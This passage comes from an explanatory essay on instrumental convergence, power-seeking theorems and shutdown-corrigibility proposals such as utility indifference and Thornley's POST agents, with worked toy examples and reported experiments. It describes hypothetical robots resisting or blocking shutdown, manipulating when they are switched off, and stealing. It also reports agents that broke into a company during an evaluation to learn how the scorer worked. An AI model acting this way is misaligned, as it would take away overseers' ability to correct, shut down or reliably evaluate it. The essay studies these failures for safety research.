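| Sequences of states | 1 | 27 | 27/28 |
| Sequences of actions and observations | 27 | 27 | 1/2 |

The robot has more reason to stay on when its utilities are over sequences of states, because a robot that is off has only one possible future, while a moving robot has 27. Alexander Turner also concluded, more generally, that random preferences over sequences of states favour gaining power even more than random preferences over single states do.

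The last row counts sequences of commands, together with what the robot observes after each. The robot can give one of three commands at each of the three steps. In the formal model it keeps giving commands after shutdown, although they have no effect, so each first action leads to 27 sequences. Turner finds no tendency towards power in this case. A real switched-off robot would give no commands, but the same reasoning applies to a robot locked in a cupboard. It can still spin its wheels in as many patterns as a free one, so a random utility on those patterns is no more likely to favour freedom.

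This kind of utility function made Shah's twitching robot a perfect maximiser. Preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms correspond to utility functions, so the same proportions hold for coherent preferences as for utility functions. If all we know about an agent is that it has coherent preferences over end states, we have some evidence that it will avoid shutdown. We have no such evidence if we know only that it has coherent preferences over sequences of actions and observations.

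In all three rows, the utilities are random numbers on a list, but nobody designs a robot by grading 54 exact sequences of commands. Designers tend to write short rules, such as one point for each delivery, and under such a rule a robot can usually earn more points if it keeps running.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney wants a result that does not depend on step-by-step rewards or a special environment. He considers finite decision trees and lets the agent have any utility function over their final outcomes. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, chooses at random when options tie, and gets its utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions may have probability zero, and the agent must almost certainly care about something.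 The utilities needn't be independent or uniformly distributed.

He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence, each of which must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. A ranking of subtrees is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked subtree as a lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1.

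Tarsney measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. In his first sense, one position gives more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available and at least one more. For example, a robot with a key to room 16 can do everything it could do without the key, and can also end up there. Tarsney proves that this ranking is strictly convergent, because some agents want what only the larger set of lotteries offers, and the rest choose at random. It isn't absolutely convergent, because a robot that wants to be in room 12 has no use for the key.

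His second sense is more demanding, since the larger set has to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. For example, an agent with a small budget might be able to give any one of three endings a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.2, while a large budget would let it raise the first probability to 0.8 and lower the others to 0.1. The large budget therefore lets the agent shift some probability to whichever ending it likes best. Ranking the large budget above the small one is absolutely convergent, because every agent that isn't indifferent between all three endings will choose the large budget and would accept at least a small risk of something bad to get it.

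The third and fourth definitions allow outcomes to be swapped before the sets are compared, as in the work of Turner and colleagues. This makes more positions comparable but weakens the conclusion. Suppose one option gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap A and B, the first option's only lottery becomes one of the second option's two. But a random agent is equally likely to choose either option, because it takes the first if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have taken the second option anyway. Tarsney proves that the third ranking is only weakly convergent. The fourth, which allows swapping but again requires the larger set to extend in every direction, is strictly convergent.

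Several of Bostrom's instrumental goals fit these definitions, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could also have had by surviving and doing nothing. An agent that gets free information can always ignore it, so it loses no options. Money, energy and computing power may work like the larger budget if they help with every goal.

### Two drinks machines

Real options seldom contain one another, so Tarsney asks whether a better measure of power could rank every pair of positions. He proves that no measure can do this if random agents must be at least as likely to choose a position as its alternative when it has at least as much power, and more likely when it has more.

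Two drinks machines illustrate the proof. Each gives out one of four drinks. The first lets the customer rule out one drink, then picks one of the other three at random. The second lets the customer name a drink, then gives out that drink with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. A customer who likes every drink but one should use the first machine, where she is certain to get a drink she likes, compared with a 5/6 chance at the second. A customer who likes only one drink should use the second, where he has a 1/2 chance of getting it, compared with 1/3 at the first.

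Knowing nothing about which drinks people like is consistent with either kind of customer. If nearly all customers are easy to please, a random one will probably choose the first machine, and if nearly all are hard to please, the second. Tarsney's conditions leave open which kind is more common, so no ranking of the two machines holds for every distribution. To predict the choice, we need to know something about how the customers got their tastes.

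A third machine that always supplies the drink the customer names would be at least as good as the other two for everybody. This is absolute power in Tarsney's sense, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It gives every agent the highest possible expected utility, so the problem of unranked options no longer arises. Real agents can at best come close to absolute power, but small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. If the third machine fails one time in a hundred and then picks another drink at random, the easily pleased customer has a 99.7 per cent chance of a drink she likes. She would do only slightly better at the first machine.

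Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have far less than that. Pursuing power in our world is also risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life. An agent that already expects to get most of what it wants may not seek power even if it is almost certain to succeed.

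### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts that power might be useful to almost anyone who had it, but doubts that this makes it rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but earning it would take more time than the money is worth to him. If power just means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, but in the same way it is useful to be able to dance the Macarena without giving anything up.

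He tests the thesis on an agent whose desires are random, independent of one another and symmetric about a common average. In a single choice between two acts, as with the faulty lift, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Later choices introduce a bias. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. If it may also care whether its desires change, it compares A after the change with the better of A and B without it. If the utilities of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

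Gallow finds a similar bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which can work against survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option at once. A resolute agent that is equally likely to prefer any plan therefore plays the first round with probability 10/11. None of Tarsney's four rankings compares the two options, because the safe option guarantees its outcome and no plan that begins with roulette guarantees any outcome.

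Tarsney replies to the charge of triviality by pointing out that an agent may run a risk for power as his first ranking defines it, and will always run some risk for power as his second defines it. This reply is less effective against Gallow's point about how we describe outcomes. Gallow assumes that agents may care about which act they took as well as what followed. In that case, no outcome can result from two different acts, so one act's lotteries can never contain another's. Tarsney's first, second and fourth rankings then can't compare any two acts, which leaves only the weakest result. His argument about survival also requires a destroyed agent and an idle one to lead to the same outcomes, which they don't if the description of the outcome includes the wreckage.

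*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five challenges to such theorems, and Tarsney wrote partly in response. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three easily confused claims: that power helps agents achieve many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

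He also objects to counting states. His example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless connected states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If the caretaker could send the robot to ten such states instead of switching it off, and the other options were three rooms, then by this counting the robot would go to Dreamland with probability 10/13. Accepting this conclusion would give us an easy way to make agents harmless. We could instead reject it because no sensible agent would care which sheep it counts, but then we can no longer treat every state as a separate chance for the agent to find something it wants.

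Thorstad's other main objection is that swapping an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but this doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person. Training also shapes an agent's goals, so the number of possible bad goals is a poor guide to how likely the agent is to end up with one. Thorstad adds that language models are good at understanding what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours for research, although what a chatbot says in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do.

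Tarsney leaves much of this unanswered. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and his third and fourth rankings depend on swapping outcomes, so Dreamland is a problem for them too. But his proof for the larger budget doesn't rely on swapping outcomes or on ignorance about the agent's goals. Any agent, including one that wants to save the whales, will choose that budget unless it is indifferent between the three endings.

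This doesn't make the choice dangerous to anybody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that they will accept whatever toppings any of the others suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Turner makes a related point with an AI confined to one half of a universe while people live in the other half. The AI would gain nothing from power over them. Agents compete for power when they want different things from the same part of the world and won't give way.

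In Thorstad's bank robbery example, whether he should want to rob the bank depends on how we describe the outcomes. If an outcome includes only how much money he has at the end, he should want a successful robbery because it gives him a larger budget. If it also includes the frightened cashier, the robbery no longer offers everything that staying at home does, so he can refuse it without giving up expected utility.

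## Can an agent care about more than how things end?

A robot that cares only about end states may have a reason to drive past the caretaker who wants to switch it off, because it can reach more end states if it stays on. One remedy, which Steven Byrnes proposed in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) as a route to corrigible AI, is to give the robot preferences about what happens on the way. A corrigible AI lets people switch it off or change its goals, and repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, but does not try to get itself switched off.

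Byrnes doubts that a ranking of end states can produce this behaviour. "The humans will remain in control" describes a whole course of events, whereas an AI could satisfy "the humans will end up in control" by taking control now and handing it back years later. Telling the AI to prefer whatever end state its overseer would prefer does not help, because the AI might resist shutdown, take the overseer's brain apart to learn what he wanted, and then bring that about.

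Byrnes proposes an AI that makes paperclips. It judges how well each plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. Byrnes argues that people already think in such terms. For example, "going to the football game" covers what we do now, what happens at the ground and what we expect afterwards.

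We can write a small version for the coffee robot. Let P be the probability of delivery, let C be 1 if the off switch works at every step and 0 otherwise, and let w be the weight on control:

Score = (1 − w) · P + w · C

One plan leaves the switch alone and delivers the coffee with probability 0.80. The other disconnects the switch, delivers with probability 0.95 and reconnects the switch on arrival. If C measured only whether the switch works at the end, both plans would get the full control score, and the robot would disconnect the switch because that makes delivery more likely. If C covers every step, the robot leaves the switch alone as long as w is above about 0.13. The weight matters more if P has no upper limit. For example, if P were the number of paperclips made, a large enough number would outweigh any fixed penalty for losing control.

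One of the three objections Byrnes considers is that a learned concept such as "in control" may break down in unfamiliar situations. He suggests that the AI could notice when the associations that make up the concept no longer agree, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person. He calls this a hard, open question, and he is not certain that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right concept.

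Another objection is that the AI might drop its preference for human control when rewriting itself, or build a successor that lacks it. Byrnes replies that a plan to do this deliberately would score very badly on control. The AI could still do it by accident.

The last objection is that an AI that doesn't care about control will make more paperclips than one that does. Byrnes agrees, but thinks the same is true of any restriction worth having. An AI that wants people to flourish is also at a disadvantage against one that would remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its factories rusting. He adds that people care about more than future states and still invented rocket engines.

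### Had earlier researchers looked only at endings?

Byrnes originally described earlier work on corrigibility as a search for the right utility function over future states, but a commenter corrected him. One paper defined rewards on histories, and another gave a reward at every step. A third defined utility on an action, an observation and a second action, which together are the complete history of its three-step scenario. So researchers had already allowed utilities over trajectories, and this had not been enough to solve the problem.

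Another commenter found the proposal too abstract to assess. The commenter argued that if it works, Byrnes should be able to describe a toy environment and write "the humans remain in control" as a utility function in it. This is difficult for the coffee robot. A utility function can easily check that the switch works, but it would also give the full score for control to a robot that leaves the switch connected and talks the caretaker out of pressing it.

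Byrnes had read Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting powerful AI systems to care purely about the distant future. In 2025 critics objected that Yudkowsky's utilities are over whole trajectories of the universe. One of them pointed out that the examples in Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on coherence first specify what the person cares about, such as the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also writes there that valuing the feeling of certainty while deciding is not mathematically improper. Byrnes added a caveat to his writing and stopped making claims about Yudkowsky's view.

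By then the two sides agreed that an AI can have preferences about more than future states, but they differed over how much this achieves. One critic argued that someone who never specifies the trade-off between two kinds of preference can imagine a different trade-off in each case, and so come to believe that the design always works. The critic added that writing down the utility function might reveal that it is very complicated, and therefore less likely to result from training. Byrnes replied that one can always include the other preferences in the utility function, and that he did not claim to have solved the problem.

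### Not lying and minimising lies

Even as a statement about trajectories, "the humans will remain in control" can mean either that the AI must not take control from people or that it must minimize how much control people lose overall. These requirements conflict when the AI could take control for an hour to stop a rival from taking it for a year.

The same conflict arises in moral philosophy over rules such as "do not lie". In 1974 Robert Nozick distinguished goals from side constraints, which limit what an agent may do to pursue its goals. Suppose the office manager asks the coffee robot whether the lift is working. If the robot truthfully says yes, he will send up two other robots, and each will tell a lie. If it says no, he will send none. A robot with the goal of minimising lies will therefore lie to him, while one that treats the rule as a side constraint will not.

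Philosophers use "consequentialising" to mean trying to recast a rule such as "do not lie" as maximising some ranking of outcomes. A utility over trajectories can take lies into account, because lies are part of the trajectory. Whether it reproduces the rule depends on whose lies it counts and when those lies are told.

| What lowers the utility | One lie now would prevent two lies by other robots | One lie now would prevent two later lies by this robot |
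|---|---|---|
| A lie by anyone | Lies | Lies |
| A lie by this robot | Tells the truth | Lies |
| A lie by this robot at this moment | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |

Only the last row matches the rule in both cases, but in that row the robot has a new utility function at every moment. At nine o'clock, its utility function doesn't penalise a lie at ten. If lying at ten would help with the coffee, the robot would choose at nine to commit itself to the lie, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and at ten it would prefer to be free of the commitment.

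A fixed utility function can avoid this if it discounts the robot's own lies steeply enough. Suppose a lie now lowers utility by 1, a lie at the next step by 1/3, a lie at the step after that by 1/9, and so on. Lying at every later step would then lower utility by only 1/2 in total, so the robot would never lie now to prevent its own later lies. The relative weights are the same at every step, so the robot does not change its mind. Any discount factor below 1/2 works.

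The match fails again under uncertainty. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an answer counts as a lie, giving it lowers expected utility by 0.3, and the robot would give it to prevent an endless series of certain lies. Any utility function specifies how much risk of a violation is acceptable, which a rule in words leaves open.

James Dreier argued in 1993 that rankings can represent any moral view if they may differ between agents. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that consequentialism would then have no content. He defined it by conditions that include a single ranking for all agents, and gave examples of moral theories that no such ranking can represent. The dispute about Rohin Shah's twitching robot is similar. For an engineer, whether a utility function is called consequentialist matters less than whether it refers to "this robot" and "now". A utility function that penalises every blocked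 off switch, whoever blocks it, could lead a robot to block its own switch to prevent two others from being blocked.

### Compensation for being switched off

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, approaches the problem by removing the agent's stake in the off switch. It adds a correction to the utility function so that the agent expects as much from being switched off as from carrying on. In a simple form, with U for the agent's ordinary utility,

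Utility = U if nobody presses the button

Utility = U + θ if somebody presses it

θ = E[U | no press] − E[U | press]

where both expectations depend on what the agent does beforehand. On its way to the junction, the coffee robot expects 0.875 if it stays on and 0 if someone switches it off. The correction θ is therefore 0.875. The robot gains nothing by blocking the button, and won't do so if blocking has any cost.

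The correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. If the wire breaks, the robot will not use any resources to repair it. It behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, so it would start a project that takes a year to produce any benefit even if its owner is almost certain to switch it off tomorrow.

A subtler fault is called managing the news. Suppose the robot can arrange for somebody to press the button whenever the corridor is crowded. If nobody presses it, the corridor must be clear, and the robot expects 0.95. The correction also rises to 0.95, so the arrangement is worth 0.95 whether or not the button is pressed, compared with 0.875 without the arrangement. The robot would sacrifice up to 0.075 to have itself switched off whenever the corridor is crowded.

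*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) briefly reviews several alternatives that researchers have proposed. One is an AI whose final goal is to be switched off and which works only to earn this, but it might misbehave on purpose to be switched off sooner. Another is an AI that is unsure of its goal. It could treat a press of the shutdown button as evidence that stopping is best, but only if it already aims at what its user wants. A third is to make the AI prefer to shut down after a fixed time, though there may be no period both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

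### No preference between a short life and a long one

Two theorems state that, under some conditions that seem innocuous, an agent will rarely be indifferent about when it is switched off. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any improvement to the long run makes it prefer that run. But both theorems assume complete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) therefore suggests instead training agents with incomplete preferences. Given two runs of different lengths, these agents would neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them.

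One such condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y.

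Thornley argues that such an agent would not necessarily block its off switch about half the time, because in the real world it chooses between lotteries, and both blocking and not blocking leave some chance of every length. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would keep it at zero whatever evidence the agent saw, and the agent would not be competent. So the two options include the same lengths but with different probabilities. The version of POST for lotteries says that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that include the same lengths.

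The next step assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Thornley expects competent agents to meet this condition. For example, if an agent fetching coffee doesn't mind which of two identical cups it gets, it would be foolish to bribe the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely.

The rest of the derivation starts by dividing each lottery into parts, one for each length. The agent has no preference between parts of different lengths, so it will not give anything up to shift probability between them. It therefore always picks option A over option B if A is at least as good at every length and better at one, even if the two options give the lengths different probabilities. Thornley calls this Neutrality. His example is an agent that badly misunderstood its task and cares only about paperclips.

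| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes after one step | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes after two steps | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one row at a time. Resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in both rows, and it does not count the better chance of a second step as a gain, so it allows shutdown. Thornley thinks resistance nearly always has this form, because it uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used directly for what it values.

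Neutrality does not settle every choice. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 at the second step. The first is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. To handle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms among lotteries of any single length, which gives a separate utility function for each length. Comparisons between even-chance gambles put the functions on a common scale, much as the fifth axiom for rewards compared sizes of preference. Together with transitivity and a weak form of independence, this implies that the agent picks the lottery X with the highest value of

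Σ uₗ(Xₗ)

where Xₗ is what the agent can expect if shutdown comes after l steps, and uₗ is the utility function for that length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action. The sum leaves this factor out. The investment scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the quick dollar 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

Designers can make a length count for less by scaling down its utility function. If they expect early shutdown one time in a hundred, they can give early shutdown one hundredth of the total weight. The agent then plans like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't change those odds. The agent may know that it can change them, but it has no preference that would make it do so.

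### What a neutral agent would still do

Neutral agents ignore how their actions affect their chance of being shut down, much as someone who was certain that nothing could affect when they would die might take up motorcycle racing. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running at the second step. The chance of reaching that step is 0.99 if it works honestly and 0.01 if it steals. On average, the user gets $100 from honesty and $3 from theft. But the agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that people can then switch the agent off and retrain it to care about the law. On his plan, developers have to get POST right at the first attempt, but can correct everything else later.

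The robot will not walk into traffic, because shutdown here means receiving a particular signal. A robot wrecked by a car has not received that signal, so its trajectory can be as long as an intact robot's, and the robot can prefer to stay intact. But under this definition, POST does not stop the robot from resisting people who pull out the plug instead of sending the signal.

The condition on costly shifts is also stronger than the barista example suggests. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the woman with two job offers goes to Lisbon or Oslo, and she can raise Oslo's chance to 0.9 by agreeing to take a pay cut if she ends up in Lisbon. Her expected family score would rise from 7 to 9.4, and her expected career score would fall from 7 to 4.5. She has no preference between these two gambles, but Thornley's condition requires her to refuse the pay cut. Thornley would ask why somebody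 who is content to leave the choice to chance should pay to change the odds. That is a reasonable question, but her preferences are a standard example of incompleteness, and she hardly seems incompetent. Developers therefore could not assume that every capable agent with incomplete preferences will become neutral.

Successful resistance may also be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose an agent that resists and is still running takes this as such evidence, and so expects 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would choose a feeble attempt that hardly ever works. This is reassuring only if the methods that take little effort are also the ones that rarely work. A neutral agent ignores the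 chance of success, so it has no reason to avoid a method that takes little effort and is effective.

The incentive to manage the news also returns. Suppose a money-making agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin decides what it can earn at the third. On heads, it is sure to reach the third step but earns nothing there. On tails, it could earn $3, but its owners will switch it off first with probability 0.8. Before the toss, the agent can build a helper that would protect it after tails, lowering this probability to 0.2. Among the runs that reach the third step, the helper raises the average total from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of those runs follow tails. The runs that end earlier earn $2 in either case, so the agent builds the helper if this costs nothing.

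After the toss, the agent would not pay to resist, whichever way the coin had landed. Its preference depends on whether it chooses before or after the toss, so the agent violates independence and has a reason to bind itself in advance or change its own preferences. If the helper costs more than about 42 cents at the first step, the agent won't build it, because the cost counts at both lengths. Thornley expects such costs to prevent most cases and the cheapest methods to be easy for people to notice, but both expectations are guesses about future engineering.

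### Coins and a delay button

Thornley and colleagues tested whether training can produce the gap that POST requires. Their agents move through small grids that contain walls and coins. In the main example, the coins are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the run ends after four steps unless the agent enters a square with a button, which adds four more steps. The agent can reach the coin worth 3 only on the longer run.

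The reward encourages variety. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row without being able to tell the runs apart, and its reward for collecting a coin of value c in run number i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, N is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is 0.9. The exponent is N minus an equal share of the earlier runs. After ten runs, eight of them long, another long run earns 0.9³, or about 0.73, times the basic reward, while a short run earns about 1.37 times. An agent that could remember its earlier runs would rotate through the lengths, but one that cannot has to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

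They measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 runs.

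| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Reward for varied lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button (an entropy of 0.199 corresponds to making the same choice about 97 per cent of the time). The others pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they did not. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

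Dividing by m requires the designer to know the most an agent could collect at each length, which is unrealistic for a complex task. In a second experiment, the researchers left out this division and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 when the coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, but an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 makes its favourite choice about 89 per cent of the time.

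These agents use a lookup table instead of a neural network, and the main results come from the grids in which they trained. More importantly, the experiments test only the first step in the argument. The agents choose at random between two run lengths, each of which is guaranteed if chosen. None of them had to decide whether to give something up for a better chance of a longer run, as resisting shutdown would require. Thornley and colleagues plan to add buttons that work only some of the time, and to test whether agents built on language models avoid giving something up to change how long they are likely to run.

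### What would have happened otherwise

Human control over a robot also depends on what the robot would do in situations that never arise. On a day when nobody presses the off switch, a robot that would have obeyed it and one that would have ignored it may go through the same steps. A utility function on trajectories must then assign both the same utility, unless the description of the trajectory includes the robot's wiring.

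Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study utilities that can differ between such cases. Their function ũ(d; y₀, y₁) depends on the decision d and on the outcomes y₀ and y₁ that would follow the two possible decisions. A doctor who wants above all to do no harm needs a utility like this, because she minds a death more if her new drug caused it than if the standard treatment failed to prevent it.

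Suppose patients survive with probability 5/6 on the standard treatment and 6/7 on the drug. The doctor's utility is 1 if she gives the standard treatment and it saves a patient the drug would have killed, 1/2 if she gives the drug and it saves a patient the standard treatment would not have saved, and 0 otherwise. If the two outcomes are independent, the standard treatment has expected utility 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the drug has expected utility 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42. She chooses the standard treatment, although fewer patients survive on it.

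The numbers come from an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which someone forced to play Russian roulette chooses between two levels of risk. Choosing the higher risk looks absurd in that example, and Gelman and Mikhaeil concluded that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who cares more about the harm bail conditions do than about the crimes they prevent, which makes the choice look reasonable. They also prove that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they maximise an expected counterfactual utility, provided the lotteries are over decisions together with the outcomes of every possible decision.

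Adding a fifth axiom gives ordinary utilities again. Under this axiom, the agent is indifferent between two situations with the same decision, the same kind of patient and the same probabilities for the actual outcome, whatever would have happened if the decision had been different. The do-no-harm doctor rejects this axiom but accepts the other four.

An observer who records only actual outcomes may still see an agent's preferences go in a circle. Suppose treatment A leads to a health score of 2, 4 or 9, treatment B to 1, 6 or 8, and treatment C to 3, 5 or 7, each score with probability 1/3. A doctor who wants the treatment more likely to beat the alternative chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and each time her choice has a 5/9 chance of giving the higher score. The theorem removes the circle as Maurice removed his, by describing the options more finely, so that "A when B was the alternative"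 and "A when C was the alternative" become different options. The axioms don't settle whether it is rational to care about that difference.

In practice, nobody can observe how the same patient would fare under both treatments. Suppose the drug never kills anyone whom the standard treatment would have saved. The survival rates can still be 5/6 with the standard treatment and 6/7 with the drug, but the standard treatment is now worth 0 to the doctor and the drug is worth 1/2 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so she should choose the drug. She cannot learn which case she is in from a trial that measures only the two survival rates, however many patients it includes.

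She could plan for the worst case that fits the data, or she could use a utility that adds up a separate term for each possible outcome, which requires only the survival rates. But such a sum cannot single out patients whom the drug kills and the standard treatment would have saved. Koch and colleagues report that such a utility always leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility when there are two treatments, but can lead to choices that no ordinary utility reproduces when there are three or more.

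## Do trained AI systems rank outcomes and act on the ranking?

So far we have given the coffee robot whatever utilities an example required, but nobody writes utilities into a large language model such as GPT-4o. Its developers train a neural network to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, satisfy its users and solve problems. When people talk about such a system's goal, they may mean a goal stated in a prompt or a specification, such as "book me the cheapest flight to Oslo", the reward that training used to adjust the network, or whatever preferences guide the trained system's choices, if it has any. Developers can look up the prompt and the reward, but they can learn about the preferences only by experiment.

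### The room with the red door

Many methods of training by reward are refinements of one rule:

Δθ = α · (R − b) · g

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, R is the reward for a run, b is the average reward, g is the direction of change that would make the run's actions more probable, and the constant α sets the step size. A run's actions become more probable if it earns more than average and less probable if it earns less. The reward affects only the sign and size of the adjustment. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or contain anything that represents it.

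Alexander Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its aim. Levine agrees that systems often do not adopt their training reward as their utility function, especially when conditions after training differ from those during it. People can also act against their own reinforcement, as when someone refuses a sweet because she expects eating it to strengthen a habit she doesn't want.

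Suppose we train the coffee robot by rewarding each delivery to room 12, and room 12 has the only red door in the building. "Go to room 12" and "go to the red door" then earn the same reward on every run, so the reward doesn't determine which one the robot learns. If painters later make room 14's door the only red one, the robot may take the coffee there. The reward function for Alice's robot left out lava, but here the reward is exactly what the owner wanted, and the robot can still learn to go to the red door instead of room 12.

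In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

Varied training also gives some reason to expect systems that choose actions for their results. If we vary the doors, the floor plans and the starting points, a robot that heads for red doors will start to lose reward. As training becomes more varied, fewer shortcuts keep working, until a delivered cup of coffee is almost the only thing the rewarded runs have in common. The 2026 exchange on Shah's post centered on this kind of pressure.

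But variety can't separate two targets that always occur together in training. If a program checks each delivery, "the coffee is in room 12" and "the program records that the coffee is in room 12" earn the same reward until the robot finds a way to get one without the other. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

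### Rewards so far, or prospects from here?

For many tasks nobody can write a program that checks the result. Developers then ask people to compare examples of behaviour and train a reward model, a function that predicts which example people will prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach in 2017. A person watches two short clips, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice is

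P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S(A) − S(B))))

where S is a score for the whole clip. A score gap of 1 means that people choose the better clip about 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95 per cent. The computer looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, and the agent then trains on these rewards.

The result depends on how rewards enter the score. Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, which adds up the rewards within the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. They propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the person's estimate V of everything that will follow from the last state:

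S = r₀ + r₁ + … + V(last state)

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. Suppose the treasure is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the treasure is five steps to the right. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. Some people may believe that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose they think the robot can also reach the treasure by taking three steps left.

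| Score | Clip A, one step left | Clip B, two steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, no wrapping | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| Bootstrapped return, person believes in wrapping | −1 + 8 = 7 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

Someone who knows that the grid has edges will choose B, although its partial return is lower. If the computer assumes that she chose by partial return, it can fit her choice only by assigning higher reward to squares on the right. It would then reward the robot for being near the treasure as well as for reaching it. Similarly, a chess fan who only wants to win may prefer clips in which her side captures the queen. A reward model that scores only what happened in the clip may then treat capturing queens as valuable in itself. This is the same mistake as rewarding the coffee robot for recharging, except that nobody made it deliberately. Christiano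 and colleagues had already noticed that their learned rewards included rewards people expected later.

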